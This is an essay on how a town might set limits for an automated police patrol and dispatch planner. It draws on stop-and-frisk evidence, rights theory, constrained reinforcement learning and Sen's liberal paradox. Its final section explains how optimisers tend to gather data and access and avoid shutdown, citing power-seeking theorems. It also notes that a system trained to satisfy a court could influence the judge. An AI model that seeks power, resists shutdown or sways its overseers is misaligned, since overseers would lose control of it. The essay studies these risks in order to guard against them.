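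At a price of 0.05 per stop of an innocent person, stopping nobody and stopping everybody are equally bad. Among 10,000 residents, no enforcement leads to 500 crimes, which cost 500. Full enforcement leads to no crimes but 10,000 stops of innocent people, which also cost 500. At 50% enforcement, 250 people attempt a crime. Half succeed, costing 125, and the police catch the other half, costing 25. Stopping 4,875 innocent people adds about 244, for a total of about 394.

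The first row describes an objective that leaves intrusion out. The formula gives 1.125, so the planner would act on everyone. Full enforcement deters all crime in this model, so all 10,000 people would be innocent. The planner would still act on everyone until *c* reaches about 0.0095, or roughly one crime for every 105 innocent people.

The last row is more worrying for a council that thinks setting a price settles the matter. When the base crime rate doubles, the best intensity jumps from 16% to 61%, and the police act on nearly four times as many innocent people. To keep the intensity at 16%, the council would have to raise the price from 0.08 to about 0.17. If it doesn't notice, enforcement intensifies without any new vote. Whether that counts as authority expansion depends on whether the council understood that it was also approving this response when it chose the price.

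Manski and Nagin think the response is correct. Murders in Chicago rose by 54% in 2016, and they argue that more confrontational policing could have been justified if gang retaliation was the cause. If the cause was that officers had withdrawn from the streets, Manski and Nagin would first restore ordinary patrols, which don't burden innocent people. The same reasoning calls for fewer stops when crime falls. But a machine would need the base rate, which nobody can observe while the police are making stops. A planner that used crime records to estimate it would create the same feedback loop as one that used them to choose patrols.

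### What New York's stops achieved

The best evidence on the benefits of stops comes from New York, where police recorded 97,296 of them in 2002 and 685,724 in 2011. The number then fell sharply during a federal lawsuit, *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which a judge ruled the force's practices unconstitutional in 2013. By 2017 it was 11,629, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (2019).

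In 2014 William Bratton, then head of New York's police, said that a city without such stops would have "anarchy". Dunn (2014), writing for the same civil liberties union, pointed out that stops, shootings and murders all fell in both 2012 and 2013. This week the NYPD (2026) announced 253 murders for the first 11 months of the year, the fewest on record. These trends refute Bratton's prediction, but they cannot rule out that stops reduce crime to a lesser degree, because many other things affect crime.

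Manski and Nagin cite an estimate by David Weisburd and colleagues that the stops of 2011 reduced crime by 2%. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) object that this figure mixes the effect of the stops with that of the extra officers making them. They studied "impact zones", where the force sent new recruits and encouraged them to stop people. Reported crime there fell by about 12% compared with other blocks in the same precincts. However, only stops based on signs of an actual crime, such as an apparent drug sale, were associated with the reduction. The biggest increase was in stops for vaguer reasons, such as "furtive movements", and these had no measurable effect.

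In *Stopped by the Police*, Tebes and Fagan (2022) used the 95% cut in stops to test whether reducing stops raises crime. They compared neighbourhoods that had similar crime rates but very different numbers of stops before the cut. Stops fell twice as far in the neighbourhoods with more stops, yet serious crime there did not rise relative to the others over the next five years. The data rule out a rise of more than 1.5% in felonies and violent misdemeanours. Sending more officers to an area did reduce those offences, which had fallen by 8% by the third year of an impact zone. *Neighborhood*, an entry in CEBCP's database of graded policing research, rates the study "moderately rigorous".

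A broader review found more evidence in favour of stops. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) pooled 40 studies, most of them American, and found 13% less crime in areas where police used stops heavily. Only one of the 40 was a randomised trial, and the reviewers accept that the visible presence of officers might explain some of the effect. Stops aimed narrowly at gun-carrying in violent places may work better than New York's mass programme; Manski and Nagin cite a review in which such campaigns cut gun violence by up to 49%. For Port Ellery, the New York results favour a planner that sends officers to streets where burglaries have occurred and gives them no credit for stopping people there.

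In these stops, officers rarely found what they said they were looking for. *Precinct or Prejudice* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) found that when officers stopped someone in 2011 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon, they found a weapon about 3% of the time, usually a knife. Tebes and Fagan looked at all stops from 2006 to 2011 and found that police recovered one illegal gun for every 770 people they stopped.

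Goel and colleagues asked how many of the stops the police could have skipped. They trained a statistical model on about 300,000 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010, using only facts the officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time and the stated grounds for suspicion. They applied it to about 290,000 stops from the next two years and ranked them by the estimated chance of finding a weapon. That chance was below 1% for 43% of the stops. The top 6% of stops yielded half of the weapons found, and the top 58% yielded nine-tenths.

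A rule simple enough to use on the street did almost as well, recovering half the weapons with 8% of the stops. An officer gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and none for furtive movements, then makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold set for that area.

The method can only remove stops that officers would otherwise have made. Goel and colleagues had no data on people whom officers let pass, so planners can't use their model to decide whom else to stop. The model also doesn't account for any deterrent effect of the stops it would remove, though Tebes and Fagan's results suggest that this effect was small. The idea was partially tested in the last four months of 2013, when weapon stops fell by 88% compared with a year earlier and the share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. If officers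 had made the same number of stops but chosen those the model ranked highest, the expected share would have been 17%.

Putting a price on intrusion similarly reduces the number of stops. Under Manski and Nagin's model, if stops have no deterrent effect, police should stop members of a group only when the group's base rate, ρ, is high enough that ρ/(1 − ρ) is at least *c*/(*a* − *b*). With *c* at 0.08, that means a base rate of at least one in eleven. Councillors may find it easier to debate how many innocent people the police may stop for each offender they catch than to debate a value for *c*, and each number can be calculated from the other.

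### What a stop costs

Manski and Nagin knew of no estimate of *c* in money. Since then, researchers have priced parts of it.

One approach is to ask people what they would pay. In *The Value of Policing*, Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 American renters to choose repeatedly between imaginary homes that differed in rent, size, school quality, violent crime or police use of force. The choices implied that a typical renter would pay $9 more a month to live where there was one fewer violent crime a year per 10,000 residents, and $35 more for one fewer use of force. People would therefore accept about four extra violent crimes to avoid one use of force. Added up across all the households in a neighbourhood, these amounts put the cost of a violent crime at about $470,000 and the cost of a use of force at about $1.8 million.

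Imaginary choices may not match real ones, so Holz and colleagues repeated the exercise with 66 students who received actual housing recommendations based on their answers. The students put even more weight on avoiding force. The researchers then used police rosters in Chicago to estimate the effect of adding one officer to a shift. An extra officer on a tactical team, which handles more dangerous work than ordinary patrol, prevented violent crime worth about $600,000 a year, against a salary cost of about $150,000. But these officers also used force about once for every 2.3 violent crimes they prevented. Based on the survey answers, they were worth hiring only if they prevented at least five violent crimes per use of force. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that an extra tactical officer is worth roughly the cost.

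Another approach is to measure the later effects of stops. Tebes and Fagan compared pupils at New York high schools where police made many stops nearby with pupils at schools where they made few. They estimate that the fall in stops kept about 660 students a year from dropping out, which they value at more than $205 million a year. Over 90% of those students were Black or Hispanic. NYU Steinhardt reports that surges in policing lowered the test scores of Black boys in middle school.

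The two approaches give very different values for *c*. Dividing $205 million by the drop of roughly 530,000 stops a year gives about $390 a stop, less than a thousandth of the cost of a violent crime. For the other approach, NYCLU's *Stop and Frisk in the de Blasio Era* (2019) reports that from 2014 to 2017, officers used force in 24% of the stops that ended without an arrest or a summons. If each of those stops was as bad as four violent crimes, the average innocent stop was almost as bad as one violent crime. With the other numbers in Port Ellery's example, the police would act on everyone at the lower value and on nobody at the higher one.

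The lower value is an underestimate because it counts only the harm from leaving school early. The higher one is an overestimate because it treats every recorded use of force as equally serious, although New York's stop forms record even an officer putting their hands on someone as force. The true value is between them, but that range leaves the council almost free to pick the answer it wants.

The cost of crime is uncertain too. Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, calls willingness-to-pay estimates "junk" and says they should not guide police operations. He divides the costs of crime into hospital bills, lost work, police labour and other countable items. Holz and colleagues acknowledge that adding up observed costs gives a much lower figure for a violent crime, about $150,000. Applied to stops, Wheeler's standard would miss most of the harm, because most of it produces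 no bill. If the police search a man in front of his neighbours and then release him, the countable loss is ten minutes' work, so an analyst using this standard would set *c* close to zero.

Petersen and colleagues found that people the police had stopped had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and 36% higher odds of a physical one. They also trusted the police less and reported committing more offences. Many of the studies could not establish whether the stops came before these differences, and people who are already unwell or in trouble may attract more police attention. If stops do lead to more offending, part of their cost belongs under *a* as well as *c*.

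A price per stop also misses people whom the police never stop but who change their route or stay at home to avoid being stopped. Surveillance widens this gap, because a camera may affect thousands of people without producing a single encounter to price. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found evidence that people react to surveillance. Visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became public. But it is not obvious how to weigh a drop in page views against burglaries.

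Even a well-chosen price applies only to the stops officers record. New York's police failed to report almost 10,000 stops in 2025, according to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026). The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* notes, though, that a court order requires them to document certain kinds of stops. Pricing each recorded stop would give officers who want good figures one more reason not to report it. Port Ellery would need someone outside the police to check a random sample of body-camera footage against the records.

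*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) examined more than 8 million stops of pedestrians and vehicles in 16 American cities and found that the stop rate varied almost a hundredfold, far more than crime did. Residents' dislike of being stopped is unlikely to vary that much, so most of these cities have probably never weighed it when deciding how often to stop people. *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* (Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues) weighed the harms of stops against their benefits in Nashville and New York. It concluded that the stops had not achieved their stated safety goals and had fallen disproportionately on communities of colour.

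### Deterrence, unequal burdens and rights

The worked example assumes that crime falls linearly as stops increase, which no one has shown. Manski and Nagin reply that linear deterrence is only a convenient special case. Their general model requires only that more enforcement means less crime, and they also solve the case in which stops deter nobody, where the best policy is always to stop everybody or nobody. With a price of 0.08, the police should stop nobody at a base rate of 5% and everybody at 10%. Since New York's mass stops seem to have deterred very little, this version may be closer to the truth. It also makes a price even less stable as a protection, because a council could not rely on enforcement rising gradually enough for someone to notice.

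A second objection is that the formula can expose innocent people to more stops because of what others of their age, sex or race might do. It sets a separate intensity for each group. Suppose that two groups in Port Ellery have base rates of 5% and 10%, and that the price is 0.08 for both. An innocent member of the second group then has a 61% chance of a stop, compared with 16% in the first, although nine in ten members of the second group would commit no crime even if there were no police.

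In New York, Black men aged 14 to 24 made up 1.9% of the population but almost a quarter of police stops from 2003 to 2013. Manski and Nagin concede that a policy can be best for the city as a whole and still leave some groups worse off. In Northwestern University's *When should the police use confrontational tactics*, Manski said that older people and white people had probably gained from the stops on balance, while young Black men who committed no crimes may have lost. Manski and Nagin propose making this trade-off openly and measuring the burden by the difference between groups in stops per person, rather than by the ratio most studies use. If yearly stops per person fall from 1 to 0.03 for young Black men and from 0.1 to 0.003 for young white men, the ratio stays at ten, but the difference falls from 0.9 to 0.027. That is a fair point about harm, but a man who is ten times as likely as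 his white neighbour to be stopped may still reasonably feel that the police treat him as a suspect.

The model also assumes that the law permits police to treat the groups differently, and the planner must drop any characteristic for which it doesn't. This is a substantial restriction because Manski and Nagin already limit the planner to fixed characteristics, since people would change any others to avoid a search, and discrimination law most strongly protects fixed characteristics such as race and sex. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) warns that police who stop young Black men more often because they expect to find more drugs may be acting unconstitutionally, even if the prediction is accurate.

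Removing race from Port Ellery's planner would not solve the problem, because the planner chooses streets, and in most cities different groups live on different streets. Goel and colleagues found that location explained much of the racial gap in New York: officers stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially public housing, where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Location did not explain the rest. Police found a weapon on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped on suspicion of carrying one, but their model predicted 3.8% for white people in the same circumstances, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop someone Black. The disparity in stops persists. Lane (2026) reports in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* that 91% of the people stopped by the force's specialised units in 2025 were Black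 or Hispanic.

The council could require the same intensity for everyone. For two equally large groups with base rates of 5% and 10%, the formula would then give 46% for both. This would spare some people in the second group by stopping many more in the first. A better remedy might be a price that rises each time police stop members of the same group. Tebes and Fagan estimate that police in New York's higher-crime neighbourhoods made 7.5 stops a year for every Black male resident aged 14 to 18. If *c* is constant, a teenager's seventh stop of the year counts as no worse than his first, and there is little reason to believe that.

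Finally, some people hold that rights should have no price. They would say that an officer without lawful grounds for a stop may not make it, however many burglaries it might prevent. Goel and colleagues agree that searching a home without a warrant is generally illegal, even though it may be an effective way to find evidence. Manski and Nagin argue that weighing costs and benefits is the best way to honour both safety and liberty, and that the trade-off exists whether or not people discuss it. They are right that a city which makes any stops has accepted some intrusion on innocent people. But their argument concerns how often the police should use a power they lawfully hold, and it doesn't establish that enough benefit would justify using a power they lack. Unlike a right that limits the police at any crime rate, a price of 0.08 can be outweighed when crime doubles, or when officials declare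 an emergency and put a higher value on preventing harm.

Someone who takes this view could still want a price on intrusion for choosing among lawful plans. If visible patrols would prevent as many burglaries as stops do, and cost the same to run, any price above zero would make the planner choose the patrols.

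## Setting limits that benefits cannot outweigh

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of rights that benefits cannot outweigh. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguished between treating rights as goals, so that a government should keep the number of violations as low as it can, and treating them as side constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever goal someone is pursuing.

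### Rights as goals and as side constraints

The difference matters when one violation would prevent several. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, A can stop W from murdering three people only by killing B, who is innocent. Someone whose goal is to minimise murders should kill B. Nozick holds that A may not, because B has a right not to be killed by A, and W's plans do not cancel that right.

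Nozick also gives an example closer to policing, in which an official punishes a man he knows is innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise burn part of a town and kill people there. In a version from Pomona College lecture notes, a sheriff could execute one innocent person to save ten from a riot. A side constraint forbids him to kill the innocent person, but none requires him to protect the ten, so he doesn't face two conflicting duties. He may still protect the ten by other means.

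Port Ellery could write either idea into its specification. Telling the planner to minimise violations of residents' rights would set a goal. Burglary also violates rights, so the planner could recommend 50 unlawful searches to prevent 60 burglaries. A rule that the planner may never recommend an unlawful search is a side constraint, and it applies however many burglaries the searches would prevent.

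Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people live separate lives. A patient may reasonably accept pain at the dentist's to avoid more pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. A society is not a single person, so sacrificing one member for the rest just "uses him and benefits the others". Critics find this paradoxical. If violations are bad, they ask, why would it be wrong to commit one to prevent more? Nozick answers that the wrongness of killing someone doesn't come from adding up bad outcomes.

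Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) raises a more damaging objection, that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that some sacrifices can't be justified by benefits to others, without showing that none can. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". Later in the book he also allows people to cross some boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation, which comes close to putting a price on rights. A council can accept Arneson's point and still want side constraints in an automated patrol planner, since it may not trust the planner to recognise the rare case that justifies an exception.

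### The price implied by a cap

Engineers express a limit as a constrained decision problem. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven versions from research on systems that learn by trial and error. In the most popular one, the designer asks for the policy π (a rule for choosing an action in every situation) that will

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

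where *R*(π) is the expected total reward, *C*(π) is the expected total cost and *d* is the cap. For the planner, the reward could be harm from crime prevented and the cost the number of innocent people stopped.

A common method of solving this problem folds the cap into the objective:

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ[*C*(π) − *d*]

The number λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier. With λ fixed, this is the price model again, with a charge of λ for each innocent person stopped. The method searches for the λ at which the best policy just meets the cap. That value is the cap's implied price, because it is the rate at which the council's reward would grow as the cap is raised. The University of Toronto tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* shows this in a small case. If *x* must equal *c*, the largest possible value of *x*² is *c*², and the multiplier is 2*c*, the rate at which *c*²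 grows as *c* increases.

A cap and a penalty have different effects once conditions change. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.08 led the police to stop about 1,520 innocent people per 10,000 residents, and 5,900 after the base crime rate doubled. Suppose the council had instead capped the number at 1,520. At first, the cap would have the same effect as the 0.08 penalty. After the base rate doubled, the police would still stop 1,520, and the cap would be equivalent to a penalty of about 0.16. The council would then be forgoing benefits worth one crime for roughly every six innocent people it spares. Councillors ought to see that figure so that they can vote to raise the cap if they think it forgoes too much.

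Some limits have no equivalent price at all, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their example translates easily to patrols. A car must spend at least a third of its time on each of two estates, and otherwise as much as possible in the town centre between them. Each hour, a car on an estate can stay or return to the centre, and a car in the centre must leave for one of the estates. Suppose the planner scores 1 for an hour in the centre and λ for an hour on either estate:

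- If λ is above 1, the car does best by parking on one estate for good.
- If λ is below 1, it does best by returning to the centre every other hour, so the estates together get half its time instead of the two-thirds they need.
- If λ is exactly 1, every plan scores the same, including parking on one estate for good.

Setting different values for the two estates doesn't help, because the car then ignores the one with the lower value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep changing the values while the car is at work, raising an estate's value whenever that estate has had less than its share. They prove that the car then meets both requirements in the long run, though an estate may get less than its share in any particular week.

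Training methods often adjust the penalty in a similar way. The multiplier grows when the system exceeds its cap, which strengthens the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical. However, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty can stay at zero until the system's average has already exceeded the cap. If Port Ellery trained its planner on real streets, the planner would learn the limit by having too many people stopped. The council should insist on training in simulation, and on separate software that rejects any plan forecast to exceed the cap.

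### Averages, single cases and priorities

Wachi and colleagues distinguish limits on expected values, which concern only "averaged" safety, from limits that must hold with certainty. If a limit of 100 stops a month applied only to the expected number, some months could have far more than 100 stops, which a limit that must hold with certainty would rule out.

| Wording of the limit | What it still permits |
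|---|---|
| On average, no more than 100 stops a month | No stops for nine months, then 1,000 in the tenth |
| No more than a 5% chance of exceeding 100 in a month | 5,000 stops in an occasional bad month |
| Never more than 100 in a month | All 100 on one Saturday |
| Never more than five in a day | Five on the same street every day |

Stricter wording usually reduces performance somewhat, because the planner has fewer plans to choose from. But a limit on a running total is easy to enforce. Wachi and colleagues show that the system can check each action against the limit by tracking how much of the allowance remains. If the limit is 100 stops a month and officers have made 93, dispatch software can show them that seven are left.

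For rare and serious harms, the council might prefer to limit the probability that they happen at all. A low enough average guarantees a low probability. If the expected number of wrongful arrests is 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one in a year can't be more than 5%. But a low probability doesn't guarantee a low average, since a 5% yearly chance of 200 wrongful arrests in one night averages ten a year. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same one-way relation in a method for controlling robots. A good average can also hide bad cases. In tests on simulated walking robots, *SHAPO* (2026) reports that standard methods lowered the average penalty for unsafe behavior but did not consistently reduce the penalty in the worst runs.

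A list of forbidden actions avoids averages. Software can easily check each plan against the list, and no forecast of burglaries will change the result. But an optimiser will choose the best action that the list omits, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If Port Ellery forbids stops outside mosques, the planner may send crews to make stops at the next corner.

The council could also rank its aims in strict order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that maximise one reward first and use a second only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, the smallest gain in the first aim then outweighs any gain in the second. A strict ranking is too strong for policing because every stop intrudes on someone. A planner that put minimal intrusion first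 would never recommend a stop, and reducing burglary would matter only when choosing between equally unintrusive plans.

The usual fix is to set a threshold. The system brings the first cost below it and then pursues its next aim. *LexiSafe* (2026) did this in simulations with separate limits on crashes and speed. The system met whichever limit was ranked first, whereas putting more weight on crashes in an ordinary weighted objective did not reliably reduce violations. A ranking also helps when two limits conflict. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that standard constrained problems treat all their limits as equally important. Port Ellery's dispatcher would then have no guidance if the only way to get a defibrillator to a dying man in time was to fly a drone over private gardens. The council has to rank the conflicting limits in advance.

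### A 2% cap on stops

Even a limit that holds every month can let the whole burden fall on a few people. Suppose a city has ten districts of 10,000 residents each, and its council lets the police stop at most 2% of the city's residents a month, or 2,000 people. If 100 stops prevent 1.1 burglaries in the Docks district and one burglary anywhere else, a planner that maximises prevented burglaries will assign all 2,000 stops to the Docks. Police will then stop 20% of that district's residents each month.

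Concentrating the stops in the Docks prevents 22 burglaries a month, only 1.8 more than spreading them evenly would. But it raises each Docks resident's monthly chance of being stopped from 2% to 20%. If the police picked people at random each month, they would stop 93% of the district at least once within a year. The cap allows this because it implies the same penalty for a stop anywhere in the city, so the planner puts every stop in the district where a stop is worth slightly more.

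To fix this, the council could cap each district at 2%, or 200 people a month. That would protect the Docks as a whole but not each group within it. If 400 young men live there, police could stop half of them every month. The council could set caps for smaller areas or for age groups, but 2% of a group of 50 is one person, and for a group of 20 the cap would forbid stops altogether. The district cap also counts people, not stops, so police could stop the same 200 people every day without breaking it.

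Personal caps limit repeated stops. Suppose that police may not stop anyone more than twice a year, and that the district cap now counts stops and allows 2,400 a year in the Docks. To use all 2,400, police would have to stop at least 1,200 different people. They could still stop each of the 400 young men twice, which is more than eight times the district's average of 0.24 stops per resident.

A council that capped how often police may stop each person would probably exempt stops that follow a specific report, since few councils would protect a man from a third stop when a robbery victim has just described him. Officers would then have a reason to describe ordinary stops as exempt. To apply the cap, they would also have to identify everyone they stop and record the names. That is a new intrusion, and the record would need rules on who may search it. The police could instead give each person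 a dated receipt to show at the next stop, but that puts the work on the people the cap is meant to protect.

All of these caps treat a two-minute conversation and a strip search alike, and none covers drones or cameras. Once the planner has used all the stops it is allowed, it may turn to whatever the council forgot to limit. Before that, if its objective includes no penalty for intrusion, it will keep using stops as long as each one prevents even a little crime. The council therefore needs both a cap and a penalty for intrusion that applies below the cap.

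### Human rights as the limit

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a similar combination for AI systems in general, with human rights as the limit. Negative rights protect people from interference such as killing, torture or the destruction of property, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as schooling. Bajgar and Horenovsky choose negative rights because countries agree on them more widely, and because every AI system can reasonably be required to respect them, whereas it would make little sense to require every system to provide pensions.

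A phrase such as "the right to liberty" is too vague for a machine to follow, so one proposal counts an action as respecting human rights if a particular system of adjudication, such as a court, would decide that it does. The court's decisions become the ground truth, meaning the correct answers from which the AI system learns. The system would use judgments, statutes and human feedback to predict how the court would rule on each plan, and would drop plans with too high a risk of being ruled a violation. The court itself would hear only a small minority of cases.

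Since almost every action carries a tiny risk of violating a right, Bajgar and Horenovsky would block only plans whose risk exceeds a very low threshold. For plans below it, the system would subtract a penalty that grows with the probability and seriousness of a violation. They also want rights to take priority over the system's other goals, which a penalty can achieve only if those goals have a maximum value. If that maximum is *R*max and the tolerated risk is *p*, the penalty for a violation can be set at *R*max/*p*. A plan with a violation risk of *q* then has an expected penalty of *qR*max/*p*. When *q* is greater than *p*, this penalty exceeds any value the plan could achieve.

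Suppose Port Ellery's planner can prevent at most 50 burglaries a month and the council tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000. The penalty is then 50,000 burglaries. A plan with a risk of 1 in 500 has an expected penalty of 100 burglaries, which is more than any plan can prevent, so it can never be worthwhile. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty is ten, so a plan that prevents more than ten burglaries could be worthwhile. (Bajgar and Horenovsky describe *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right. But a *p* of 0.999 would make the penalty barely larger than *R*max, so the formula works only if *p* is the tolerated risk.) The protection fails if anyone raises the maximum benefit without raising the penalty, for example by telling the planner during a riot that lives are now at stake.

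Giving rights priority is complicated because courts weigh most rights against other things. Bajgar and Horenovsky follow the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who distinguishes rules from principles. A rule is a definite command, which people either obey or break. When two rules conflict, the law must specify which one prevails, as when an exception for self-defence limits the rule against killing. A principle is a command to achieve something as far as the facts and the law allow. When two principles conflict, such as free speech and privacy, neither automatically takes priority, and a court weighs them in the circumstances of the case.

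The ban on torture protects an absolute right, which no public interest can outweigh. But absolute rights are rare. Most rights are qualified, so the state may restrict them under conditions set by law, often after a proportionality test. When a court rules on whether a search violated someone's privacy, it has therefore already considered what the search was likely to achieve. The expected benefits help determine where the limit lies, although they can't outweigh it once it is set.

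A planner that predicts such a ruling has to estimate the benefits of its own plan, and could exaggerate them. Bajgar and Horenovsky think AI could learn to imitate how courts weigh such cases, but they also say that exceptions in the public interest should be clearly defined beforehand or left to a public authority with the legitimacy to judge. The second approach is safer for a police system. The planner could apply exceptions that Parliament or the courts have already defined, and refer anything else to a person.

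Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military and security uses and concentrate on civilian systems, where the goal can be to eliminate rights violations. Policing is harder because the police lawfully interfere with people's rights every day. Something has almost certainly gone wrong if a cleaning robot locks someone in a room, but Article 5 of the European Convention may permit police officers to lock someone in a cell, depending on what they suspected and why. A lawful arrest can look identical to an unlawful one from outside, and the dispatcher that sent the officers will have few of the facts that distinguish them.

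Caution doesn't solve this problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky would have an uncertain system ask a person for help or, where it is safe, do nothing. Doing nothing is not safe when a woman calls because her husband is breaking down the door. It can also be unlawful. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police who know of a real and immediate risk to someone's life must take reasonable steps to prevent it, a duty that Nozick's sheriff did not have.

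The court is also a weaker source of correct answers in policing than the proposal needs. Most stops never lead to a court case, and when one does, much of the evidence comes from the police's own records. Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that a system trained to satisfy a judge has an incentive to influence the judge, and leave this as an open problem. A police system that drafts officers' reports would be well placed to influence the judge.

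### Sen's liberal paradox

Port Ellery might hope to do without limits by choosing a better objective, one that counts all of its residents' wishes, including the wish to be left alone. The Indian economist Amartya Sen found a basic obstacle to this. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of ranking social outcomes can always meet three modest conditions:

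- It works whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher. (This is the Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)
- At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether they themselves read a certain book.

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain for obscenity. A prude would prefer that nobody read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

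The prude should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The lewd man should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it, so the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking goes in a circle.

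An objective that adds up everyone's preferences always meets the Pareto condition, however it weights different people, so by Sen's theorem it will sometimes override a choice that the council meant to guarantee. This happens because people have preferences about how others live. Residents often call the police about neighbours who are doing nothing illegal, and a planner scored on residents' satisfaction would count those callers' wishes too.

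The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied that liberalism protects a choice only when the choice doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen (1971) called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. His answer applies to policing, where people most need a right when others object to what they are doing.

Others have suggested that the two men could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man will not. Both would prefer that to the lewd man reading it. But the lewd man could still pick up a copy the following week, and a contributor to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objected that the state would then have to enforce the contract against him. Officials would have to check what he reads at home, even though the bargain was meant to reconcile liberty with welfare.

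The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should lose a right when using it would leave them worse off by their own standards. This removes the contradiction in Sen's example, but it makes a person's rights depend on what everyone else wants. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 result by Hun Chung in which rights and the Pareto principle conflict again under more sophisticated assumptions. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination faces a version of the same paradox, and that excluding troublesome preferences does not easily resolve it.

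Nozick's reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is the most useful for someone writing a specification. He argued that people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then ranks only the options that remain, so rights are not part of the ranking. The lewd man reads the book and the prude does not, though both may wish it were the other way round. For Port Ellery, this means removing the choices it guarantees to residents from the planner's options before the planner compares benefits, and accepting that everyone involved may sometimes have preferred a different result.

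## Keeping the system from extending its own reach

Taking a choice away from a system protects residents only if the system can't get it back. Port Ellery's dispatcher may start with the caller's words, a map and the position of every vehicle. If it can also open new databases or request camera feeds, it has options the council didn't review.

### Why access helps with almost any objective

Suppose a caller says "Mill Lane" and hangs up, and the city has two Mill Lanes ten minutes apart. Without more information, the dispatcher sends the one available ambulance to the wrong street half the time. Access to phone locations would cut the average arrival time for such calls by five minutes. The caller's medical history might save another minute by showing which crew to send, and cameras along the route might save a few seconds. An objective that counts only arrival time rewards the system for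 acquiring all three.

In principle, a system that picks the best of its options can't do worse on its own objective when it gains another, because it can leave the new one unused. The same is true of extra information if getting it carries no penalty. This holds whether the objective is arrival time, arrests or fuel costs. For the patrol planner, data on school absences or benefit claims might improve burglary forecasts very slightly, which is reason enough to collect it if access carries no penalty. An instruction to reduce crime therefore rewards collecting data on everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this general pattern, known as instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means because those means are useful for so many ends.

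### What the theorems on power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Their agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state. They define the power of a state *s* as

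POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)] over possible reward functions

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent looks far ahead. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

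One state offers more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, with some states' labels swapped. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. They also prove that the action keeping more options open is optimal at least as often as the alternative, provided the agent can reach either set of futures only by making that choice now. Shutdown is usually a single state the agent can't leave, so an agent maximising its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes a model with four places to settle, one of them shutdown, in which at least three-quarters of the shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

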